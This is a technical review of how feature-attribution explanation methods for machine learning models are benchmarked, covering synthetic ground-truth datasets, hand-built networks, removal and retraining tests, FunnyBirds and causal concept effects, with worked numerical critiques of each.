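The 2026 presentation applies PatternGAM to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. Some features predict death on their own but contribute little to the model, and others are suppressors. A third group, which Clark and colleagues call "negative suppressors", is somewhat informative, but the model uses them in the opposite direction from their association with death. A doctor who read the model's curve for such a feature would get the direction of the association wrong. Hospital records have no known correct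 attribution, so these cases illustrate the method without testing whether its attributions are correct.

### Does a network have to use every informative pixel?

The benchmarks count every informative pixel as correct, but a network may need only some of them. Clark and colleagues accept that a map showing only the pixels a network uses "must be considered equally correct". Such a map would still score lower on precision and EMD.

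How much this matters depends on the noise. When noise is strong, a network has to combine many pixels to classify accurately. For the linear task with white noise, the published settings imply that the best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

z = α/(1 − α) × √(4,096/2).

With α = 0.03, z is 1.40 and the best possible accuracy, Φ(z), is about 92%. A classifier that uses a fraction q of the signal can reach at most Φ(z√q), which is 84% for q = 0.5. The trained networks reached 88% to 90%, so they must have used well over half of the signal. It is therefore reasonable in this task to treat all the informative pixels as the correct answer.

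In the XOR task with white noise, α is 0.1, z is 5.03, and Φ(z√q) is the probability of getting the sign of one shape right. With half of each shape (q = 0.5), a network can get each sign right 99.98% of the time and the label right 99.96% of the time. The networks were between 99.9% and 100% accurate, so they could have ignored half of the informative pixels without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

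In the brain scans, a network could ignore even more of the informative features. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so one could in principle be enough to classify the slice. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses only one, a map that highlights only that lesion is entirely correct about the network, but its precision is only about 25%. Oliveira and colleagues observed that maps generally did not highlight all the lesions. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may not have used all the lesions.

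IMA solves this problem because it gives the map with one lesion a perfect score of 1. But a map that highlights all four lesions also scores 1, even if the network uses only one of them and the map is wrong about the other three. None of the three metrics can detect this error, because they compare the map with the data and not with what the network uses.

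## How can a benchmark know what the model itself uses?

Suppose the labels in a dataset depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could predict the labels accurately from C and D alone. A benchmark that took A and B as the correct answer would then mark an attribution to C and D as wrong, even though those are the features the model uses. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why designing the data does not determine what a model learns from them.

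In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top-left edge. The second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower-right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the objects near the edges. When shown only the central objects, it got one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network did not use the centre at all. The test shows only that the central objects were not enough to decide the class, since they could still have shifted the output a little. Either way, a benchmark that counted both objects as equally important would have been wrong about this network. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives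 a similar example, in which a trained network's behaviour does not match the importance scores built into its dataset.

A benchmark can use a network built by hand or a model with a known formula, so that the features the model uses are known. Without a known answer, it can test the trained model directly by removing the features that an attribution ranks highest.

### A network with weights set by hand

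Zhang and colleagues built a network that finds the most common colour in an image. Each image contains several patches, each in a different colour, on a dark grey background. The network uses ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with 0, and the researchers chose every weight themselves. It works as follows:

1. **Compare a number with i.** The first layers compute G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)). For whole numbers, this is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise.
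2. **Recognise the number N.** The next layer computes I_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x)), which is 1 only if x = N. With N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1.
3. **Recognise a colour.** A pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue value. The detector for the orange (255, 127, 0) computes ReLU(I₂₅₅(red) + I₁₂₇(green) + I₀(blue) − 2), which is 1 only if all three values match.
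4. **Count the pixels.** Convolutional layers add up the detector's outputs. On an image of 6 by 6 pixels, a 3-by-3 filter with all weights equal to 1 produces four partial sums, and a 2-by-2 filter adds these together.
5. **Compare the counts.** A final step turns the counts for the different colours into probabilities.

The correct attribution follows from this design. Pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability, pixels of the other patches lower it, and the background has no effect. All pixels of the same colour matter equally. One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, roughly half as many as a small standard image network has.

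The researchers scored each attribution map by precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the attribution covers those pixels). They combined the two into an F₁ score and counted any score below 0.5 as a failure.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | When the sign of the scores did not count | When positive and negative pixels counted separately |
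| LIME | With two of three ways of dividing the image into patches | With the other way of dividing it |
| Integrated Gradients | With the true background colour as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Occlusion, which covers pixels and measures the change in output | With the true background colour as the cover | With a slightly wrong colour |
| Grad-CAM | For positive pixels, against a blurred version of the correct answer | Cannot show negative pixels |

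DeepSHAP often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. A user could therefore trust it here to locate the relevant pixels, but not to show which class they support.

The result for Integrated Gradients is less clear. If the network only counted, background pixels would score 0 with either baseline, because it counts neither black nor dark grey pixels. But Zhang and colleagues also made a version that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, including black, as trained networks often do. This is probably why the black baseline failed. If so, the scores may correctly describe how the output changes between a black image and the actual one, which is not what the benchmark counts as correct.

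Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that fails on the network is not universally faithful, but that passing proves very little. How much a failure matters depends on how closely the network resembles a trained one, and they accept that the resemblance is incomplete. For example, moving any colour value of an orange pixel slightly up or down lowers the detector's output, so every counted pixel sits exactly on a sharp peak in that output, where the gradient is not well defined. A method that relies on gradients could therefore fail on this network and work on a trained one.

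### Rules and coefficients

With tabular data, the model can be a written rule. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates artificial classifiers for which the reason for each decision is known by design. These classifiers are not trained, so they cannot learn the wrong rule. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such classifiers can only test methods that work from inputs and outputs, like LIME. They cannot test methods that use a network's layers, because they have no layers.

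The guarantee also does not extend to a new model trained on the classifier's decisions. *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, a guide to the teex software library, describes how to turn Guidotti's classifiers into datasets with labels and correct explanations. Those explanations describe the original classifier, but a network trained on the dataset may reach the same decisions in another way.

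Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. They took the weights, or coefficients, as the correct attribution. The table shows, for two real datasets, how well each method's ranking of the features matched the ranking by coefficients, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method | Credit data (HELOC) | Income data (Adult) |
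|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The benchmark's design determines in advance that SHAP will seem to do badly. The gradient of a logistic model is its coefficients multiplied by a single number, so its ranking is always perfect. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the output away from the average prediction, which also depends on the feature's value. Suppose the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and an applicant has an average x₁ but an x₂ that is 3 units above average. By the coefficients, x₁ is more important. SHAP, applied to the weighted sum, gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3. Both are correct, because the coefficients describe the effect of a small change, while SHAP describes what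 moves this applicant's output away from the average.

Integrated Gradients normally multiplies gradients by each feature's distance from the baseline, so its ranking should depend on the applicant's values, as SHAP's does. Because its perfect score required matching the coefficients for every applicant, the version in the benchmark must have left out this multiplication.

Agarwal and colleagues also added a little random noise to the features each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. On the credit data, the average change was 0.076 for the gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. The response to a little noise also depends on the coefficients, so this result is not independent evidence for the gradient.

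Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the correct answer from a trained network instead. They lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record how much the network's output falls. On a similarity measure where 1 is perfect, the gradient scored 0.98, a rule-based method called LORE scored 0.78, and LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored between 0.56 and 0.64. But the change in output after such a small step is almost the same quantity as the gradient, so the gradient again scores highest nearly by definition.

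### When features interact

A neural network has no list of coefficients to use as the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a dataset, SynthGauss, meant to give an accurate network only one rule to learn. The data form well-separated clusters. Within a cluster the features are independent, so the network cannot substitute one for another. Each cluster has its own weights, and a random mask sets about three quarters of them to zero. The features with non-zero weights are the correct answer for every case in the cluster.

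The paper states that any accurate model will follow these weights, but its theorem is about the most accurate model. A slightly less accurate one could ignore a feature with a small weight. The mask may also give an importance of zero to a feature that the model needs to identify the cluster and apply the right weights. Feature 1 is an example, because the first cluster is centred where feature 1 equals 6 and the other features equal 0. An importance of zero is correct for small changes to feature 1, but not for changes large enough to move a case into another cluster.

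Feature 1 interacts with the others here, because its value determines what they do. The simplest interaction is a product, as in

f = x₁x₂ + x₃.

Raising x₁ by 1 changes f by x₂, so no single coefficient describes the effect of x₁. The effect is 3 when x₂ = 3 and −3 when x₂ = −3. Reasonable measures of importance give different results even for a single case. Let x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and x₃ = 4, so f = 10. Suppose the features are independent, each with an average of 0.

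| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 removes the whole product, so the measures in the middle rows count it twice and their values add up to 16. The Shapley value divides the product between the two features, so its values add up to 10. x₃ is therefore the least important feature by three of the measures and the most important by the Shapley value. A benchmark that uses any one of these measures as ground truth will give lower scores to methods that correctly compute another.

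*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses gradient × input for a benchmark with three artificial tasks. Each has 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after noise is added. In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features. The sparse task also uses five features, with formulas such as sin(x₀) + x₁². The interaction task uses six, and one of its scores is the product of two features plus a third, as in the example above. The remaining features in each task are pure noise. For each case, a feature's correct attribution is the slope of the true score with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, ignoring signs.

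Katakam used the benchmark to test a new method, also called AGOP-IxG. The method computes the gradient for every training case to find the directions in which the network's output usually changes. To explain a case, it emphasises these directions in that case's gradient, then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from the average.

The table gives the rank correlation with the correct answer, followed by the share of attribution on noise features. Attribution spread evenly over all features would put 75% on noise in the first two tasks and 70% in the third.

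| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) |

LIME did well on the linear task and badly on the others, as expected of a method that fits a linear model around each case. AGOP-IxG came first in every column and took less than 0.1 seconds per dataset, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP.

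However, the correct answers come from the formulas that generated the labels, while the attributions explain a trained network. The networks were 92%, 85% and 84% accurate on new cases. Katakam reports 100% accuracy on the training cases, including those whose labels the noise had changed. A network must have memorised those labels and could have used the noise features to do so, in which case attribution on noise features may be correct. Katakam leaves out misclassified test cases for a similar reason, but the network may use noise features in the other cases too. Because the new method filters out unusual directions, it would reduce the attribution on noise features whether or not the network used them.

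The formula for the correct answer is also flawed, because it uses the score of only one class. If a feature had the same weight in all three scores, raising it would shift them equally and could never change the label. The feature would still count as important under the formula, although using it would not help a network predict the label.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

Removal tests need no formula for the correct answer. The best known, pixel flipping or deletion, masks the pixels with the highest scores and records the model's output for the predicted class. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise the result as

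Deletion = (1/L) Σₖ f(x with its k highest-scoring pixels masked), with k running from 1 to L.

A low value is good because it means the output fell quickly. One can also mask the lowest-scoring pixels first, and then a high value is good.

The simplest difficulty arises when either of two features is enough to produce the model's output. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, for "reject", if an applicant has a low income or a high debt, and 0 otherwise. If an applicant has both, correcting either problem alone leaves the output at 1. If importance is the change caused by removing one feature, both features score 0, although together they account for the entire decision. The Shapley value gives each ½ because it averages over both orders in which the features can be added, and in each order the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing.

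Deletion does better than removing each feature on its own because it continues until both income and debt are gone. Suppose there is a third feature that the model ignores, such as the applicant's postcode. If an attribution ranks income first, debt second and postcode third, the outputs after each removal are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of ⅓. If it ranks the postcode second, they are 1, 1 and 0, with an average of ⅔. A lower average is better, so the first ranking correctly comes out ahead. With images, though, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels to keep the images fairly normal. If pixels that can replace one another cover more than 15% of the image, even a perfect ranking may not lower the output.

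The 15% limit exists because masking creates artefacts, such as sharp edges that the network never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of these artefacts with two versions of their colour-counting network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that responds to them unpredictably. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods using three removal tests and compared these rankings with one based on the known correct answer.

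| Removal test | Rank correlation, network ignores unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation, network responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (add the highest-scoring pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n (mask random groups of n pixels and compare the change in output with their total score) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With unpredictable responses, insertion says almost nothing about which methods are faithful. It agreed only moderately with the correct ranking even without them.

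### Retraining and filling in

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to deal with these artefacts. It replaces the highest-ranked features with their average value in both the training and the test data, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen the replacement values in training, so they are no longer unfamiliar. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly.

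But accuracy after retraining depends on what the new model can learn, while the attribution describes the original model. If the original model uses only the centimetres column in the table that records height in both centimetres and inches, a correct attribution ranks that column first. Once it is removed, the new model can use the inches column without losing accuracy, so ROAR would treat the correct attribution as a failure. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it measures how informative the features are, not how much a given model uses them. They add that the shape of the masked area can itself reveal the class.

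The three-feature example from the first section shows both this problem and the effect of suppressors. The target is Y = C + U, the model is f = E − N with E = Y + N, and C is a cause of Y that the model ignores. The table gives the mean squared error after replacing one feature with its average. The retrained model is the best linear model.

| Feature removed | Error of the original model | Error of a retrained model |
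|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 1 |
| N (the suppressor) | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing the suppressor makes both models worse, because neither can then correct for the noise in E. Removal tests therefore still give high scores to attributions that highlight suppressors, even after retraining.

ROAR can even favour a feature that the original model ignores. Once E is removed, the retrained model uses C. Removing C as well raises the error from 1 to 2, while removing N instead of C leaves it at 1. ROAR therefore scores the ranking E, C, N above E, N, C, even though the original model uses N and ignores C.

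Katakam applied ROAR to two real datasets, removing up to half of the features. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, so lower is better. The five methods scored between 0.394 and 0.401 on the income data and between 0.374 and 0.383 on credit-card defaults. AGOP-IxG, which did best on the artificial tasks, came last on the income data. Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features. The scores may also be close because removing features had little effect on accuracy, whichever method ranked them. The original accuracy on the income data was 81.5%, so the area would be 0.408 if removing features did not lower accuracy at all. Even the best ranking therefore lowered it by less than 3 points on average, perhaps because the remaining columns contained much of the same information.

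ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original model. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the masked area harder to recognise. The method suits images better than tables, because a table column has no neighbours to average. It cannot show what was behind a removed object, but benchmarks that render their own images can draw the scene again without the object. None of these methods helps with the rejected applicant, for whom removing one feature changes nothing.

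### How far the tests agree

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 metrics, counting variants, on eight image datasets and concluded that the metrics appear to measure different properties of an attribution map. This confirms and extends a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that scores depended heavily on details such as whether masked pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results varied between datasets, including those of the check that randomises a network's weights, so they advise recomputing the metrics for each use. That helps with differences between datasets, but a user still has to decide which metric to follow when two conflict.

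Better measurement cannot always resolve such conflicts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a model with four features that are each either on or off. The output is 20 when all four are on, and turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

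This example compares three attributions by three criteria. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in output when that feature is turned off. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the two highest-ranked features stay on, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are turned off, so higher is better.

| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
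|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best by one criterion. The model has a defined output for every combination of features, so artefacts don't explain the difference. Turning a feature on never lowers the output, so the model is not especially strange. Feature 1 matters most when all the other features are on, but it adds little when only feature 2 is on.

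Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing criteria in a common form and argue that such disagreements are to be expected. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It could be a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a set of features the output depends on, or a set that is enough to produce the output. Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of interpretation should depend on what the explanation is for.

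Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit. The notice must give the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation does not allow lenders to omit any. For the applicant with a low income and a high debt, removing one feature at a time would identify no reason. Either reason alone would satisfy sufficiency, but the natural reading of the rule is that the notice should give both.

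Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by a Shapley value that compares the applicant with an approved applicant. This method would give each reason ½ under this lender's rule, so a notice with room for two would include both. But these notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications. A model that added ½ for each problem would produce the same two scores, so the applicant could not learn from the scores that paying off the debt alone would change nothing.

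## What does it mean to intervene on part of an image?

A lender can delete the debt from a loan application and rerun its model, because a table stores debt in its own column. In an image, an object such as a tumour or a bird's beak appears as hundreds of pixels, whose values also depend on the lighting, the camera angle and anything in front of the object. To remove the object, a benchmark designer has to decide what those pixels would have shown without it.

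### Pixels do not cause the label

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, use handwriting to explain what causes an image's pixels. Someone decides to write a 7 and makes pen marks, which determine the pixels. The label causes the pixels, so editing the pixels afterwards cannot change what the person meant to write. A photograph has many causes, including the objects in the scene, the background, the lighting and the camera. Goyal and colleagues call these causes concepts. One concept, such as a car, affects many pixels, and each pixel depends on several concepts.

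A classifier's output depends only on the pixels. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that the pixels always cause the prediction but that it is rarely meaningful to treat them as a cause of the true attribute. In an example from *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), a classifier misses a tumour in a brain scan. The paper's method then looks for roughly the smallest change to the fewest pixels that changes the classifier's output to "tumour". Those pixels cause the output, but editing them has no effect on whether the patient has a tumour.

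Causation runs from concepts to pixels to output, and a researcher can intervene on the pixels or on the concepts. Setting pixels is easy and requires no theory of how images arise, but blanking out a region creates the unfamiliar images that undermine many removal tests. Changing a concept can produce a natural picture, but only if the researcher can regenerate the same picture with just that concept changed, as computer graphics allows.

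### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Every bird has the same body, with one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings attached. These parts make 2,592 combinations, and the researchers picked 50 at random as species. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary from picture to picture. The dataset has 50,000 pictures for training and 500 for testing.

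To measure how much a part matters to a network, the researchers draw the same scene without it and compare the network's scores for the bird's species:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part).

When a part is removed, the software draws what was behind it, so the picture has no grey patch or wing-shaped hole. To familiarise the network with incomplete birds, the researchers removed between zero and five parts at random from each picture in half of the training set. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so its training label divides the probability equally among all species that have the remaining parts.

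This solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but only for networks trained in this way. A network that has never seen a bird without a beak might respond to one unpredictably, and the benchmark cannot test that network's attributions.

The researchers enlarge each part's outline slightly to include the edges, then add up the attribution map's pixel scores inside it to get one score per part. They then apply six tests.

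| Test | What a good explanation does | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | Marks a set of parts that is enough to identify the species | Completeness |
| Preservation | Marks parts that keep the prediction the same when all others are gone | Completeness |
| Deletion | Marks parts whose joint removal changes the prediction | Completeness |
| Distractibility | Leaves out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5% | Completeness |
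| Single deletion | Ranks the parts in the same order as g | Correctness |
| Target sensitivity | For two other species that each share two different parts with the bird, highlights the parts that belong to each | Contrastivity |

All scores run from 0 to 1. Correctness is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between g and an explanation's scores for the parts. A correctness of 0.5 means no correlation, and anything lower means the explanation tends to rank the parts in the wrong order.

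### Finding the parts is easier than ranking them

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows some of them, with ρ calculated from the correctness score. RISE covers random areas of the image and averages the effects. BagNet and ProtoPNet are networks with built-in explanations. BagNet classifies small patches separately and adds up the results. ProtoPNet compares patches with examples it learned in training.

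| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | ρ | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Vision transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
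| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.46 |

Most explanations found the right parts but ranked them poorly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be unable to convey relative importance, or that one score per part may be too simple to describe what a network does. BagNet comes closest to treating each part separately and had the best average over the three dimensions, which gives some support to the idea that such scores are too simple for most networks. But RISE ranked the parts slightly better on a transformer, which has no such structure.

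Taking the absolute values of Integrated Gradients lowered contrastivity on all three networks, for example from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50. The sign of a score helps show which species a part counts against, but many of the benchmarks described earlier discard it.

ProtoPNet's poor result depends partly on how one converts its explanation into scores for the bird's parts. Hesse and colleagues assigned each learned example's score to a rectangle, which can cover several parts. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) instead multiplies a map by the outline of each part and adds up the result. Hesse and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct conversion and advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

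Newer methods have not solved the ranking problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports correctness scores between 0.44 and 0.78 for six methods on the same three types of network, so the best was no better than RISE in 2023. The paper's own method, a variant of Integrated Gradients that reduces gradient noise, had the highest completeness on every network, but its correctness was only 0.61 to 0.77.

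### Redundant parts score zero

The low correctness scores may also be a fault of the benchmark. Removing one part at a time is an attribution rule too, and it gives no credit to parts that can replace each other, like the two reasons for rejecting the loan applicant. Suppose a network gives a bird 10 points if it has the right tail, the right wings or both, and 2 more for the right beak. If a bird has all three, removing only the tail or only the wings doesn't change its score, while removing the beak lowers it by 2. The rule therefore ranks the beak as the most important part, although 10 of the bird's 12 points come from its tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test relies on a simplifying assumption that the network processes each part individually, which may not be true.

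Most of these species can be recognised from any four of their parts. For any species, 21 of the other 2,591 possible combinations of parts differ from it in only one part. The 49 other species are a random sample of those 2,591 combinations, so the chance that none of them differs from it in only one part is about (1 − 21/2,591)⁴⁹, or two thirds. A bird of such a species has the same training label with one part missing as it does when complete, and a network that had learned the task perfectly would give the species the same probability in both pictures.

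The benchmark still measures differences because f is the network's raw class score, which can change while the probability stays close to 1. But for most species, these changes don't affect the answer the network should give. They may be hard for an attribution to reproduce, and a user may not care about them.

The completeness tests handle redundancy better. The synthetic data check accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species, so it could give a high score to an explanation that names the beak and eyes when the network uses the tail. The preservation test would catch this error, because the network would fail on a bird with only a beak and eyes.

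The drawing software also allows a better measure of importance. Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the training pictures included birds with any number of parts missing, so all 32 should resemble training pictures. One could compute the network's score for each combination and derive exact Shapley values. In the example, the tail and wings would get 5 points each and the beak 2. Shapley values are only one rule for assigning importance, but a user with all 32 scores could apply whichever rule fits the question.

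### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. They first turned each bird into a white silhouette on a black background. Without colour, some species looked the same, so they kept 47 of the 50. For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded each point's distance from the centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a wing from the sequence, they removed it from the silhouette and traced the outline again. The tabular data have three features, and the intervention is the small decrease described in the previous section.

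They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, a variant of SHAP for time series. The table gives the average overlap between each method's distribution of importance and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means they did not test the method on that type of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
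| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method works well on every type of data. The scores support this, but the three columns measure slightly different things. Removing a wing from an image is a large change, whereas the test on tabular data uses a tiny step, which favours the gradient.

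The results for silhouettes also depend on the metric. LIME has the lowest overlap but the highest score, 0.93, on a version of AUROC that compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient score about 0.5 on that metric, no better than chance. LIME and Kernel SHAP do well because they first divide the image into patches of similar pixels, which separates the bird from the background. On a white silhouette, this separation requires no knowledge of the network. The overlap scores also vary widely around their averages. The gradient's standard deviation is 0.43, which is possible only if most images score close to 0 or close to 1.

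The researchers remove a part from a silhouette by setting its pixels to black, which cuts a hole in the body where a wing overlaps it. In the original pictures, the software instead draws the body behind the missing wing. If the training silhouettes come from those pictures, the network was not trained on images with such holes.

Removing a part such as a wing from an outline also generally changes the outline's length, so every later point moves to a new position in the sequence. The researchers keep the centre fixed so that distances remain comparable, but the measured effect still includes the network's response to this shift. RISE may have done best on time series partly because it masks long stretches at a time, and the correct answer also consists of long stretches with equal importance. Kernel SHAP treated every point as a separate feature and found almost nothing.

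### The effect of changing one concept

A part is something one can remove, but many concepts are not. A bar in a picture has to have some colour, for example. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, the average change in a classifier's output when someone sets a concept C from outside:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)].

The other concepts keep their values. If a picture shows a bicycle beside a car, setting "car" to 0 removes the car and leaves the bicycle.

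The obvious alternative is to collect pictures with and without cars and compare the classifier's average outputs:

E[f(image) | C = 1] − E[f(image) | C = 0].

This comparison is misleading if cars and bicycles usually appear together. The pictures with cars then contain more bicycles, so a bicycle detector gives them higher scores even if the cars themselves have no effect on its scores.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the difference with pictures of a single bar, which a classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. They varied how often each kind of bar was red or green, trained a classifier on each version, and changed the colour of the bars in the test pictures. They also computed TCAV scores, which measure sensitivity to a named concept.

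| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | Causal concept effect of colour | Difference between red and green pictures | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the classifier ignores colour. A classifier that uses only orientation would still show a difference of about 0.2 between red and green pictures, because 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. In the last row, colour does affect the output, but comparing red and green pictures exaggerates the effect. When the researchers pasted an object into 99% of bathroom photographs and 1% of shower photographs, the simple comparison also exaggerated the object's effect, giving 0.84 when the causal effect was 0.69.

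An average over many images can hide what happens in one of them. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) notes that something else in a particular image may cover or overshadow the property being studied. It therefore changes one property of a single image step by step and tracks the model's output.

Researchers must also choose whether a change to one feature should carry through to the features it affects. Suppose someone edits a portrait to make the person older. Under the definition by Goyal and colleagues, hair colour stays the same, so the measured effect of age excludes any effect through grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues add a causal model of the concepts themselves. If that model includes an arrow from age to hair colour, the hair can turn grey too, and the measured effect includes that change. Both answers are correct,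 but a benchmark that scores attributions against one will penalise a method that estimates the other.

### When a generative model makes the edit

Nobody can rerun the process that produced a real photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a compact code, to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. When they sampled both pictures from the generator, the estimates were close to the true effects, at 0.59 against a true 0.58 for the most biased set of bars and 0.65 against a true 0.69 for the most biased set of bathrooms. When they started from a real picture and generated only its altered version, the estimates were only about half the true effects, at 0.30 for the bars and 0.35 for the bathrooms.

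For photographs of celebrities, the researchers had no true effect to compare with, so they used another image generator to change people's hair colour and obtained similar results. This is weaker evidence, because both generators learned from photographs in which hair colour and sex may be correlated, so both could make the same mistakes. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator may add a car when it is meant to add a bicycle. They propose checking that an irrelevant dummy concept has no effect and that the label itself has a large effect, but note that a generator can pass both checks and still give wrong estimates.

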